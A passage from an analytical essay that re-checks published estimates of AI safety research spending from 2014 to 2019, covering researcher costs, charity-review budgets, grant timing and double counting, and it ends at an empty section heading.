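Pay is only part of what an employee costs. OpenAI had $7.06m of staff costs and $4.18m of other expenses, including $2.33m for cloud computing, according to the copy of its return on Siviq, a website that presents non-profits' tax filings. That is 59 cents of other expenses for every dollar spent on staff. At that ratio, someone on $172,917 costs about $275,000, and Farquhar's $300,000 corresponds to pay and benefits of about $188,000.

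Dividing OpenAI's total spending by the 52 employees on the return gives a lower figure, $216,000. But the count of 52 probably includes everyone on the payroll at any point in 2016, when OpenAI was still hiring its first team, so a full year of one person's work would have cost more.

Other evidence from the time points to higher pay. *AI engineers commanding six figure salaries* (Feldman, 2017) relays a New York Times report that typical AI specialists, including people fresh from a PhD, could get $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock. The report drew this range from nine people who worked at big technology companies or had considered their offers. The range is probably a fair guide to pay at Google Brain, and a worse one to pay at a non-profit that had no stock to give. OpenAI's pay rose later. Dario Amodei, who was probably the half-time researcher in Farquhar's estimate for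 OpenAI, earned $384,167 there in 2018, by then as a research director. Adding other costs at the 2016 ratio brings that to about $0.6m.

A cost of $600,000 is therefore a reasonable high-end assumption for 2016, but too high as a best guess. It doubles the companies' spending from $1.60m to $3.20m and raises the total from $6.56m to $8.16m. Applying a cost of $477,000 to DeepMind only would raise the total to $7.15m.

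A DeepMind researcher cost $477,000, nearly twice MIRI's $250,000 per researcher, so Farquhar's warning that company spending might exaggerate the field's growth was better founded than it appeared from his own numbers. The difference in pay was wider, since MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, earned $70,000 in 2016 and Yudkowsky earned $122,490.

### How many people, and for how long

The number of company researchers is about as uncertain as their cost. The ranges in Farquhar's text allow four to seven people, compared with 5.3 in his data, if his 0.5 to 1.5 for OpenAI and Google Brain applies to each of them. At $300,000 per person, the 2016 total would be between $6.16m and $7.06m. Errors in the number of people and the cost per person would compound. Seven people at $600,000 each would cost $4.2m and bring the total to $9.16m, though both figures are unlikely to be that far off in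 the same direction.

Timing pulls the other way, because Farquhar's $1.0m for DeepMind pays for a full year of people who mostly arrived at the end of 2016. He based it loosely on one existing researcher and three new hires. Suppose the three started on 1 November:

$$\$300{,}000 + 3 \times \$300{,}000 \times \tfrac{2}{12} = \$450{,}000$$

This is $0.55m less than he entered, and it reduces the 2016 total to $6.01m. DeepMind's safety spending would then have been almost flat from 2015 to 2016, and most of the growth would have come in 2017.

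The two DeepMind errors mostly cancel. If the same people cost $477,000 a year rather than $300,000, the $450,000 becomes about $720,000 and the total becomes $6.28m. That is within 5% of Farquhar's published total, but mostly by luck.

OpenAI's $0.15m for 2015 is harder to defend. It represents half a researcher for a whole year, but OpenAI's founders announced it only in December 2015. The 2016 return gives 2015 as the year of formation, but lists setting up the research team and building a safety team among its 2016 achievements. Half a researcher for the last three weeks of December would have cost less than $10,000. Removing the entry lowers the 2015 total to $3.13m. Farquhar may have meant to count safety work that OpenAI's future staff were doing elsewhere, but he didn't say so.

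### Which assumption matters most

The assumed cost per company researcher affects the 2016 total the most, but this isn't true for earlier years. The table below shows how changing one of Farquhar's assumptions at a time, while keeping the rest, affects the totals in millions of dollars.

| Change | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 |
| Company researchers cost $600,000 each | 1.75 | 3.98 | 8.16 |
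| DeepMind's three new hires start on 1 November 2016 | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.01 |
| OpenAI spends nothing on safety in 2015 | 1.75 | 3.13 | 6.56 |
| FHI spends $0.5m a year on AI, besides SAIRC | 1.45 | 2.98 | 6.36 |
| FLI's grantees start spending in September 2015 | 1.75 | 3.91 | 6.46 |
| FLI's grantees spend the whole first slice in 2015 | 1.75 | 5.17 | 6.25 |

There were no company teams and no FLI grants in 2014, and MIRI's figure is reliable, so the total for that year depends on how much of FHI's work was about AI. If FHI had a $1m budget and spent half of it on AI, the total was 17% lower than Farquhar estimated.

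The 2015 total depends most on Farquhar's assumption that FLI's grantees, apart from SAIRC, spent nothing that year. His 2016 entries for FLI money come to about $1.89m. If that is 37% of the awards on the schedule, those awards total roughly $5.1m. Starting the schedule a year earlier would move the $1.89m into 2015 and raise that year's total by 58%. Spending in the field would then have tripled in 2015 and grown by only 21% in 2016, rather than doubling steadily.

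A full year's shift is probably too much, because FLI expected most projects to start around September 2015. But teams are unlikely to have spent a full year's money in the four months that remained. The September row is more realistic because it assumes that each team spent a third of its first year's money by December and continued through the schedule at the same pace. Under that assumption, the field's spending grew by 65% in 2016 rather than 100%. Farquhar's lag could still be right if universities were slow to release the money, but checking that would require the grantees' own accounts.

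None of this would have mattered much to someone choosing a cause in early 2017. Even the $8.16m total lowers AI safety's neglectedness score on 80,000 Hours' scale by only about 0.2 points, and spending more than tripled between 2014 and 2016 in every row of the table.

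## What the yearly charity comparisons add

Farquhar's data end with 2016 and a forecast for 2017. The most convenient record of what individual groups spent after that is a series of charity reviews by a donor who writes under the name Larks. Every December from 2016, Larks reviewed the year's AI safety research, but never added up a total for the field. The closest Larks came was a remark in 2018 that the field was still growing in funding and researchers.

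The reviews were meant to help donors choose between organisations, roughly as GiveWell does for global health charities. Larks read what each organisation had published during the year, judged how valuable it was, and compared that with the organisation's spending. The judgements were subjective, and Larks admitted having "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science". Taking budgets into account was supposed to make the reviews fairer to small groups. In 2018, for example, Larks preferred the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge group that also works on many kinds of risk. GCRI had arguably produced at least as much as CSER, on about a seventh of the budget.

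Rough figures are good enough for comparing charities. The bigger problem for anyone who wants a total is that Larks mostly gave budgets for groups that could use a donation, so the best-funded groups were the most likely to be missing. The 2017 review has no budget for CHAI because it wasn't looking for money. The 2018 review discusses eight pieces of work from DeepMind but gives no costs, because Larks thought that individual donors could hardly support a team inside Google.

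### What the groups had spent and what they planned to spend

The organisations supplied most of the numbers, some of them privately. In 2016 and 2017 Larks also sent drafts to several organisations, which gave them a chance to correct mistakes. The table below shows money that Larks reported as spent. CSER and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), a group of mostly philosophers at Oxford, reported in pounds and by academic year.

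| Organisation | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MIRI | $1.65m | $1.75m | $1.9m | $3.75m | $6.0m |
| FHI | – | £1.1m | – | – | – |
| CHAI | – | – | – | $1.45m | $2.0m |
| CSER | – | – | – | £789,000 (2017–18) | £801,000 (2018–19) |
| GCRI | $98,000 | $170,000 | $117,000 | $140,000 | $250,000 |
| Ought | – | – | – | $0.5m | $1.0m |
| AI Impacts | – | – | – | $90,000 | $316,398 |
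| Effective Altruism Foundation | – | – | – | $836,622 | $1.125m |
| GPI | – | – | – | – | £600,000 (2018–19) |

Ought was a San Francisco non-profit that tested whether people could solve hard problems by splitting them into small pieces that are easy to check. The Effective Altruism Foundation mainly ran a research institute that studied, among other things, how advanced AI might cause suffering on a huge scale.

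The next table shows budgets, targets and other plans. The 2016 review has no column because Larks gave only spending that year.

| Organisation | 2017 review | 2018 review, for 2019 | 2019 review, for 2020 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MIRI | $3.5m for 2019 | $4.8m | $6.8m |
| CHAI | – | $3m | $2.15m |
| CSER | £750,000 a year | $1m | £1.1m (2019–20) |
| GCRI | – | $0.5m | $250,000 |
| Ought | – | $1m | $2.5m |
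| AI Impacts | $60,000 a year | $360,000 | $325,000 |
| Effective Altruism Foundation | – | $925,000 | $995,000 |
| GPI | – | $1.5m | £1.4m (2019–20) |

Even the spending figures are partly estimates, because each review came out before the year had ended. The estimate of $1.9m for MIRI's 2017 spending was about 10% too low, since its tax return shows about $2.1m.

Larks's figure for FHI's 2016 spending can be used to check what share went to AI safety. Farquhar's data alone were not enough to do this. FHI spent £1.1m that year, which Larks converted to about $1.38m, and Farquhar counted $1.20m of AI safety spending there, including SAIRC. If Larks's figure also includes SAIRC, AI safety made up 87% of FHI's spending. The pound was stronger before the Brexit vote that June, so the total may have been closer to $1.5m. The AI safety share would then be about four-fifths, roughly what Farquhar's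 2014 figure implies.

Most of the other budgets cover everything an organisation did. CSER is the exception, because Larks estimated in 2017 that it spent "a bit less than half" of its £750,000 on AI risk, or perhaps $450,000. GCRI worked on nuclear war, asteroids and food supply after a disaster as well as AI, but Larks gave no split for it. GCRI's spending fell by nearly a third in 2017, when its grants from the US Department of Homeland Security ran out.

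### Who is missing

FHI, one of the largest groups in the field, asked Larks to leave it out of the 2017 review, which also lacks a figure for CHAI. The remaining figures, for MIRI, GCRI, AI Impacts and CSER's AI work, add up to about $2.5m, just over a quarter of the $9.1m in Farquhar's forecast for the year.

FHI returned to the comparisons in 2018, but it didn't answer Larks's emails about donations that year or the next. Larks could report only that Open Philanthropy had awarded FHI $13.4m over three years, mostly for AI safety research.

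The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a non-profit that provides university research groups with staff and other support, asked Larks to remove its section from the 2018 review after publication, and Larks reluctantly did so. The 2019 review covered BERI again, this time including its grants. BERI had given away $1,615,933 in a year, including $600,000 to MIRI, so adding BERI's grants to MIRI's spending would count some of the same money twice.

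Some university researchers had no budget of their own to report. Larks was impressed by how much relevant work came out of the Australian National University, but the costs of the academics and students who did it were included in the university's. CHAI, CSER and GPI were also inside universities, but they had their own funding and could say roughly what they spent.

### A total for 2019

The 2018 review has enough planned budgets for a rough 2019 total. The remaining large gap is FHI, and a third of its Open Philanthropy grant can stand in for a year's budget. In millions of dollars, MIRI, CHAI, CSER, Ought, AI Impacts, GCRI and FHI then come to

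$$4.8 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 0.36 + 0.5 + \frac{13.4}{3} \approx 15.1$$

This total leaves out GPI, whose work Larks thought was valuable but not directly about AI safety, and the Effective Altruism Foundation, which would add at most $0.9m.

The true total could be lower than $15.1m, because several of the groups worked only partly on AI. Counting only half of CSER's budget would take off $0.5m. FHI matters much more, as it makes up 30% of the total. A third of the grant is more than three times FHI's total spending in 2016, and Larks thought in 2018 that the institute was short of talented people rather than money. Oxford also required FHI to have the money for a researcher's whole contract before hiring them, and according to GPI those contracts lasted four or five years. So FHI could have committed a lot of the grant in 2019 without spending it. If it spent $2.8m on AI that year, about double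 its whole 2016 budget, the total would be about $13.5m.

Actual spending could also have been higher than this figure, which leaves out company safety teams. At Farquhar's assumed cost of $300,000 each, every ten researchers would add $3m. At DeepMind's average cost per employee in 2016, ten would add nearly $4.8m, as much as MIRI's planned budget. In 2018 FLI also awarded $2m to ten researchers, mostly university professors, and some of that money was probably spent on work in 2019.

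The $15.1m total for 2019 is 2.3 times Farquhar's $6.56m for 2016, but the two totals cover different groups. Farquhar included $1.6m for companies and more than $1m for academics on FLI grants, and the 2019 figure includes neither. Comparing the same organisations in both years is better. MIRI and CHAI together had $1.8m in Farquhar's data for 2016, and Larks reported that they spent $8m in 2019, more than four times as much. This doesn't mean the whole field quadrupled, because CHAI had barely opened in 2016 and MIRI was growing unusually fast.

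### How well the plans held up

At the end of 2017, MIRI aimed to spend $3.5m in 2019. It passed that amount in 2018, and by then Larks was reporting a 2019 budget of about $4.8m. In its appeal to donors at the end of 2019, MIRI (2019) put the year's spending at around $6m.

That was 25% more than the budget in the 2018 review, and 71% more than the first target. It was also outside the range of $4.4m to $5.5m that MIRI had published a year earlier. MIRI had revised its estimates internally in the first quarter of 2019, and $6m was near the top of the new range. So the published budget was out of date within a few months, and an estimator relying on it would have had no way to know. (The $6m is itself a rounded figure. A MIRI staff member expected the final amount to be below $6m but definitely above $5.5m.)

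MIRI did not overspend by hiring more researchers than it had planned. At the end of 2017 it wanted around ten new research staff within two years. By the end of 2019 it had eight more and a ninth due to start in February, which would bring the research team to 20. That implies 11 people at the end of 2017 and 19 at the end of 2019. Over the same two years, its annual spending went from about $2.1m to about $6m:

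$$\frac{2.1}{11} \approx \$190{,}000 \qquad\qquad \frac{6.0}{19} \approx \$316{,}000$$

These averages cover all of MIRI's spending, including administration and recruitment. In 2019 it ran eight workshops for computer scientists and paid all the participants' expenses. But MIRI described staff salaries as the vast majority of its costs, so workshops are unlikely to explain most of the increase. By 2019 MIRI, a non-profit, was spending more per researcher than Farquhar had assumed for company researchers in 2016. Multiplying MIRI's new headcount by its old cost per researcher would have given an estimate of about $3.6m.

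Other groups' spending also differed from their plans, mostly in the opposite direction. The table compares the spending planned in the 2018 review with the spending reported in the 2019 review, in millions of dollars. CSER's figures are converted from pounds at $1.30 per pound.

| Organisation | Planned for 2019 | Spent in 2019 | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MIRI | 4.80 | 6.00 | +25% |
| CHAI | 3.00 | 2.00 | −33% |
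| CSER | 1.00 | 1.04 | +4% |
| Ought | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| GCRI | 0.50 | 0.25 | −50% |
| AI Impacts | 0.36 | 0.32 | −12% |
| Total without FHI | 10.66 | 10.61 | −0.5% |

GCRI's $0.5m figure was a third of the $1.5m it hoped to raise for three years to pay its key staff full time, so it was more a fundraising target than a budget. GCRI received one donation of $250,000 around the time of the review and spent about that much in 2019. The error for CHAI is harder to explain, because Larks had seen its detailed finances and still overestimated its 2019 budget by 50%.

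The planned total for these six groups was almost exactly right, because the $1.2m MIRI spent over its budget cancelled out the shortfalls at CHAI and GCRI. This was luck, since the planned total would have been 13% too high if MIRI had kept to its budget and the others had spent what they did. Still, the close match suggests that $15.1m was a decent estimate of what these groups would spend if FHI used its grant evenly. FHI's actual spending is the only figure that can't be checked against the reviews.

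Together the six organizations spent about $7.0m in 2018 and $10.6m in 2019, an increase of roughly 50%. MIRI accounts for more than 60% of that increase, so extrapolating the whole field's growth from these figures would mostly mean extrapolating MIRI's, which depended on large donations and its own hiring plan.

Larks also recorded how much money the groups had in hand, to gauge how urgently they needed donations. At the end of 2019, MIRI, CHAI, Ought, GCRI and AI Impacts had $16.4m in cash and pledges between them, after spending $9.6m that year. Donors had given or promised them enough for about 20 months at the 2019 rate, and the groups had not yet spent any of this money on research.

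## Totals from grant records and extrapolation for 2018 and 2019

Nobody seems to have published an update of Farquhar's row-by-row table for 2018 or 2019. The nearest substitutes are an 80,000 Hours estimate that donors in effective altruism were giving $40m a year to AI risk in 2019, and the philosopher Toby Ord's range of $10m to $50m for 2020. The first is based mostly on a foundation's grants, and the second looks like Farquhar's number scaled up. Neither covers 2018, but both methods can be extended to that year.

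### How 80,000 Hours got to $40m

The $40m figure comes from a table in 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), which divides $416m of giving among ten causes. Global health received 44% and AI received 10%, slightly less than biosecurity. 80,000 Hours worked out the figures in early 2020, called them extremely rough, and had not checked them with the people involved.

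The AI row has two ingredients. One is Open Philanthropy's grants for AI risk, averaged over 2017 to 2019 with some minor adjustments. The other is a share of $30m a year that 80,000 Hours guessed all other donors gave to causes concerned with the long-term future and to building the movement itself. Ignoring the adjustments, the calculation is

$$\text{AI in 2019} = \frac{G_{2017} + G_{2018} + G_{2019}}{3} + s \times \$30\text{m}$$

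where $G$ is the value of the AI grants that Open Philanthropy awarded in each year and $s$ is the share of the other donors' money that went to AI.

80,000 Hours based $s$ on impressions and didn't publish it. But AI makes up a third of the table's money for the long-term and movement-building causes, so a third is a reasonable guess for $s$. That would mean $10m from other donors and $30m from Open Philanthropy, or about $90m of grants over the three years.

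The $30m is the less reliable figure. 80,000 Hours added up the medium-sized donors it knew about and rounded up a bit, spending little time on it because the sum was small next to Open Philanthropy's giving. Assuming a third of the money went to AI, the AI row would be $35m if the true amount was half the guess, or $50m if it was double.

80,000 Hours also used the $30m guess to estimate donations for farm animals, which provides a weak check on it. About $9m had gone to effective altruism's animal welfare fund, compared with $11.6m to its funds for the long-term future and for movement building. Applying the same ratio to $30m gives $23m a year for animals. Animal Charity Evaluators claimed to have influenced about $11m of donations in a year, roughly half of that, which 80,000 Hours found plausible. If the $30m were $15m instead, Animal Charity Evaluators would have influenced nearly all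 the animal donations, which is harder to believe. This check assumes that donors outside the funds split their money the same way as donors to the funds.

The $40m estimate covers only donors associated with effective altruism. It leaves out what Google spent on safety researchers at DeepMind and what governments spent on relevant university research, so it would be lower than the world's total even if every input were right.

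### What averaging does to large grants

80,000 Hours averaged over three years because Open Philanthropy's grants were uneven from year to year and often lasted three years or more. For example, in 2016 Open Philanthropy gave CHAI $5.6m for five years. In March 2017, a month after Farquhar published his analysis, it awarded OpenAI $30m in general support, at $10m a year for three years. In 2018 it gave FHI $13.4m for three years.

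The table below spreads each grant evenly over its term and treats the award year as a full first year. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Grant | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CHAI | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI | – | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | – |
| FHI | – | – | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| All three, spread over their terms | 1.1 | 11.1 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 5.6 |
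| All three, by award year | 5.6 | 30.0 | 13.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Both series total $49m, but funding in 2018 fell by more than half when counted by award year and rose by 40% when spread over the grants' terms. Counting by award year shows no funding in 2019, although all three organisations still had money coming from these grants. A chart of Open Philanthropy's AI grants by award year would have the same problem wherever a large multi-year grant appeared, though its smaller grants would fill some of the gaps.

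The 80,000 Hours rule does surprisingly well here. Averaging the award-year figures for 2017 to 2019 gives $14.5m, compared with $15.6m when the grants are spread out over time. The whole difference is CHAI's $1.1m, which the average misses because Open Philanthropy awarded that grant in 2016. The two methods match exactly for three-year grants awarded from 2017 to 2019, because both count a third of each grant toward 2019.

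The average fits other grant lengths less well. If CHAI had received its five-year grant in 2017, the average would have assigned $1.9m of it to 2019 rather than $1.1m. A one-year grant from 2017 adds a third of its value to 2019, though the recipient should have spent it long before. The average therefore lags behind spending when a funder's short grants are growing. Using a single award year would probably cause a larger error than any of these.

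For 2018, the same rule would average these three grants over 2016 to 2018, which gives $16.3m, again close to the $15.6m in the spread-out series. Extending this to all of Open Philanthropy's AI grants would be straightforward, but the figure for other donors would still be a guess, and a worse one if their giving was changing quickly.

Spreading a grant evenly over time also only approximates actual spending. It probably places some of CHAI's and FHI's spending too early, because neither could hire quickly.

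### Whether to count the OpenAI grant

How much of the OpenAI grant counts as safety spending is a harder question than its timing, because OpenAI also did a lot of AI research that was not about safety. Open Philanthropy made the grant as part of its work on AI risk, so the 80,000 Hours figure presumably includes $10m from it, a quarter of the total.

Farquhar would have counted very little of this grant, since he put OpenAI's safety spending at only $0.45m for 2017. The $9.55m difference between that figure and $10m is larger than his $9.09m forecast for the entire field that year. Counting the whole $30m grant in 2017 would give more than three times his forecast.

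Farquhar was trying to measure spending on safety research, which doesn't include the salaries of people training game-playing systems, so the whole grant shouldn't be counted. It could still all be called a safety donation, because Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement and Open Philanthropy hoped to influence how the organisation approached safety. If that influence made a dangerous outcome less likely, the grant reduced risk somewhat, however OpenAI spent the money.

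Counting only research would reduce the $40m to about $30m. OpenAI's safety team had probably grown by 2019, so the earlier figure of $0.45m is too low for that year. Ten researchers at Farquhar's figure of $300,000 each would cost $3m, bringing the total to about $33m.

That is still about twice the $15.1m estimated for 2019 from recipients' budgets. Some of the gap must be money that went to people and groups not counted in that estimate, such as university researchers, and some may be money that recipients had been promised but had not spent. The rest could easily be error in the 80,000 Hours guesses.

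### Counting people instead

80,000 Hours also estimated how many people worked on each cause, using a 2019 survey of people involved in effective altruism. Among the most engaged respondents, 18% of the work was on AI, after adjusting for people who named several causes. 80,000 Hours applied that share to about 2,400 people and estimated that 430 worked on AI.

It then valued everyone's labour at $100,000 a year, which it said could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The resulting $43m of labour and the $40m of funding add up to $83m. This total is not an estimate of spending, because donations already pay many of these people's salaries and so their work is counted twice. The $100,000 was also meant to reflect what their labour was worth over a career, rather than what anyone paid for it.

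Most of the disagreement was about the value placed on each person's labour. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *How are resources in EA allocated across issues?*, one reader argued for something closer to $400,000 a year. The reader guessed that more than 20 people doing direct work could each earn over $10m a year if they worked to earn money to donate instead, and that their current work was presumably more valuable than that. The author found this plausible but replied that the estimate covered a wider group, whose members might donate several times less on average. Using $400,000 per person would value the labour of 430 people at $172m, without changing the amount of money in the field.

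Divided among the 430 people in the headcount, $40m comes to $93,000 each, well below the roughly $316,000 that MIRI spent per researcher in 2019. So either most of the 430 cost far less than a MIRI researcher, or much of their pay came from outside the $40m.

Both are likely. People working at companies would appear in the survey but not in the donations, while students and administrators cost less than experienced researchers. The survey also didn't measure full-time equivalents. Another commenter pointed out that adjusting for multiple answers doesn't remove generalists whose work only partly concerned a cause. 80,000 Hours later noted in a correction that the count of about 2,300 it had relied on included people at the second-highest level of engagement as well as the highest. Multiplying 430 by a researcher's cost of $300,000 would therefore give a total of $129m, which is much too high.

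### Scaling up Farquhar's total

Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risk, puts 2020 spending on reducing the risk from AI at $10m to $50m. The range includes both the 80,000 Hours figure and the sum of recipients' budgets. Its lower end is just above Farquhar's $9.09m forecast for 2017, which Ord probably used as a starting point.

If so, the range allows for almost any plausible rate of growth. Going from $9.09m in 2017 to $10m in 2020 requires annual growth of about 3%, and reaching $50m requires about 77%. At those rates, spending in 2019 would have been between $9.7m and $28m. The $40m from 80,000 Hours is within Ord's range for 2020, but it is more than steady growth from Farquhar's forecast would give for 2019, even at the higher rate. Much of the $40m depends on counting OpenAI, so the conflict is smaller than it seems.

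Choosing a growth rate gives single figures for the missing years. In millions of dollars, starting from $9.09m in 2017:

| Yearly growth | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 39%, Farquhar's forecast for 2017 | 12.6 | 17.6 | 24.4 |
| 50%, six groups' growth from 2018 to 2019 | 13.6 | 20.5 | 30.7 |
| 100%, Farquhar's estimate for 2016 | 18.2 | 36.4 | 72.7 |

The estimate in the last row is implausible. The doubling in 2016 came largely from FLI's grants reaching universities for the first time, which could only happen once, and if spending kept growing at that rate, it would exceed even Ord's upper limit by 2020.

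The first two rows give $17.6m and $20.5m for 2019. These totals include company researchers, so they should be higher than the $15.1m from recipients' budgets. Adding ten such researchers at $300,000 each raises the $15.1m to $18.1m, which is between the two totals. The agreement with the 50% row is little evidence that either figure is right, because that growth rate comes from most of the same organisations as the $15.1m. The 39% row is a somewhat better test, but it assumes that the growth in Farquhar's loose forecast for 2017 would continue for another two years.

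## Money counted twice and money left out

The $40m from donors' records and the $15.1m from recipients' budgets cover much of the same money, so adding them to get $55m would count that money twice. Double counting is harder to avoid when money passes through several organisations and each publishes its own figure.

### Following Musk's gift

Musk gave FLI $10m in 2015, and FLI set aside $6m of it for a first round of grants. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that FLI had to spend this money at $2m a year for three years, so funding any shorter projects would make it hard to use the full amount. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, which eased that problem and paid for good proposals that FLI would otherwise have turned down.

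The two sums come to about $7.19m. The Future of Life Institute put the value of its awards at $7.1m, but the 37 amounts it listed add up to $6.70m, and its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5m for the same round. An estimator therefore has several totals to choose from, even before any double counting.

Some of the money appears more than once even on the donors' side. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* records the same $1,186,000 as Open Philanthropy, because Moskovitz and Tuna give through Good Ventures. FLI made its grants from a donor-advised fund, an account at another charity from which a donor recommends grants. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation managed the fund, so the money passed through one more organisation.

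The largest grant, $1.5m, went to SAIRC, which FHI shared with CSER in Cambridge. The Oxford Martin School published *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) on 2 July, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published an announcement with the same title (2015) 12 days later. Both name FLI, Musk and Open Philanthropy, so a careful reader can tell that they describe one grant, but someone adding up headlines could count £2m.

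MIRI won $299,310 in the same round, with $250,000 for its own research over three years and $49,310 for AI Impacts, which it hosted. The table shows, in millions of dollars, what happens if an estimator adds together the donors' gifts, FLI's grants and the recipients' funding.

| Whose records | SAIRC | MIRI and AI Impacts | Whole round |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Donors | 1.50 | 0.30 | 7.19 |
| FLI | 1.50 | 0.30 | 6.70 |
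| Recipients | 1.50 | 0.30 | 6.70 |
| Sum | 4.50 | 0.90 | 20.59 |

The round would look about three times as large as it was. Using Musk's whole $10m, $4m of which FLI was keeping for later grants, would bring the sum to $24.6m.

Farquhar avoided most double counting by listing money where the work was done, so Musk and Open Philanthropy have no rows in his data, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) has rows only for its own outreach and conferences. According to FLI's *2016 Annual Report* (2017), it spent $2.6m that year, including $2.2m (84%) on research grants. Counting those grants as well as the grantees' spending would have raised the 2016 total by a third. Still, Farquhar's warning that he might have missed some duplicates was probably justified.

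### Rows that may overlap in 2016

The clearest duplicate is the $0.09m for MIRI's FLI research grant. MIRI (2015), an appeal to donors, gave a planned budget of $1.825m and said FLI grants would pay for about $100,000 of MIRI's 2016 budget. Farquhar's $1.75m for MIRI is the reduced version of that budget, so it almost certainly already includes the FLI money.

The $0.02m for AI Impacts probably wasn't counted twice, because MIRI's projected spending for 2016 left out the funds earmarked for the project. The projection covered pay for existing researchers, new researchers and administrators, general running costs and research events, which add up to exactly $1.825m. MIRI (2016) also left Katja Grace, who ran AI Impacts, out of its count of researchers because a separate pool of money supported her work.

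Farquhar's three MIRI rows differ from MIRI's tax return by about $0.1m. A gap of that size would be expected if the return included AI Impacts' costs and only the research grant was counted twice, but an ordinary budgeting error could also explain it.

The AI Impacts figure may be too low. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, expected the $49,310 to last from September 2015 to September 2016. Roughly $35,000 of it would then fall in 2016, about twice the amount in Farquhar's schedule. She also had $8,700 from FHI to cover the months before September 2015. Open Philanthropy later gave AI Impacts $100,000 over two years via MIRI, so the project's money kept passing through other groups' accounts.

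It is less clear where to count Owain Evans's Oxford grant for teaching AI systems to infer human values, which contributes $0.08m in 2016. FLI's list gives the recipient as the University of Oxford, but both MIRI and the Oxford Martin School wrote that the grant went to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, describes Evans as a postdoctoral fellow with an FHI title, and FHI's *Annual Review 2016* covers his research as part of the institute's own.

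FHI had the grant, but it's unclear whether the $0.70m that Farquhar took from a conversation already included it. He labelled the $0.70m "macrostrategy" and filed Evans's grant under technical research, which suggests that he kept them apart. But FHI had other people doing technical safety research, including Stuart Armstrong, and they don't have a row. Armstrong's work is missing from the total if the $0.70m covers only macrostrategy, but if it covers technical work too, Farquhar may well have counted Evans's grant twice.

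There may be a fourth overlap. Farquhar listed the $0.04m from Owen Cotton-Barratt's grant under the Centre for Effective Altruism, as FLI did, but the Oxford Martin School named FHI as the recipient. Both men were well placed to notice a mistake, since Cotton-Barratt commented on Farquhar's analysis and Farquhar worked at the Global Priorities Project, which FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism ran together.

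| Row | 2016 ($m) | Budget that may include it | Duplicate? |
|---|---:|---|---|
| MIRI's FLI research grant | 0.09 | MIRI | Almost certainly |
| AI Impacts | 0.02 | MIRI | Probably not |
| Evans's grant | 0.08 | FHI | Unclear |
| Cotton-Barratt's grant | 0.04 | FHI | Possible, but less likely |

If the first three are all duplicates, $0.19m was counted twice, or 2.9% of the $6.56m total. Adding the fourth raises the share to 3.5%. The amount counted twice is most likely between $0.09m, if only MIRI's grant is a duplicate, and $0.17m, if Evans's grant is too. The corrected 2016 total would then be between $6.39m and $6.47m.

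An error in FLI's own rows may more than cancel this out. Farquhar entered $0.08m for FLI's outreach and conferences in 2016, but FLI's accounts show about $0.34m (7% of that year's spending for outreach and 6% for conferences). His figures match 37% of what FLI had spent on these in 2015, so he seems to have applied the grantees' schedule to money that FLI had already spent. Correcting this would add at most $0.26m to 2016 and about $0.23m to 2015. Both corrections are probably a bit too large, because FLI's outreach also covered nuclear weapons.

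### Adding a funder's awards to a recipient's budget

Combining a list of grants with a list of budgets can produce much larger errors. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records an October 2017 award of $3.75m over three years. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) says the yearly $1.25m was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend each year from 2018 to 2020.

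The estimate was therefore $2.5m a year, with Open Philanthropy paying half and other donors paying the rest. Adding the grant to the budget gives

$$\$2.5\text{m} + \$1.25\text{m} = \$3.75\text{m}$$

which is 50% too high. Open Philanthropy usually avoided providing more than half of an organisation's funding. For any group where it kept to that rule, 50% is the most that this mistake can add, as long as the estimator spreads the grant over its term.

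Counting the whole grant in the year it was awarded can cause a larger error. The table below shows MIRI's actual spending and two grants, in millions of dollars. The first grant is the $3.75m, and the second is $2,652,500 over two years, which Open Philanthropy awarded in 2019 on top of its earlier support. The last row assumes that the first grant started in 2018 and the second in 2019.

| Method | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
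|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MIRI's spending | 2.10 | 3.75 | 6.00 |
| Spending plus grants, booked in the award year | 5.85 | 3.75 | 8.65 |
| Spending plus grants, spread over their terms | 2.10 | 5.00 | 8.58 |

(MIRI's spending in 2018 happens to equal the size of the first grant.)

MIRI's spending grew by 79% in 2018, but the middle row shows a fall of 36%. That row overstates the three-year total by 54%. Its 2018 figure is exactly right, so checking only that year would not reveal the error.

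The same mistake would have distorted the 2016 total for the whole field more. Open Philanthropy recommended about $11m of AI grants that year, including $5.56m for CHAI, $2.4m for the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, about $2m for FHI and $500,000 for MIRI. Adding the $11m to Farquhar's total would give $17.6m.

Little of the extra $11m had reached researchers by then. MIRI's *Post-fundraiser update* (2016) includes the $500,000 in MIRI's revenue of $1.73m for the year, so that part would be a real duplicate. But Farquhar guessed that CHAI had spent only about $0.05m. Most of the $11m was for later years and would be counted again as the recipients spent it.

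### Work outside the estimates

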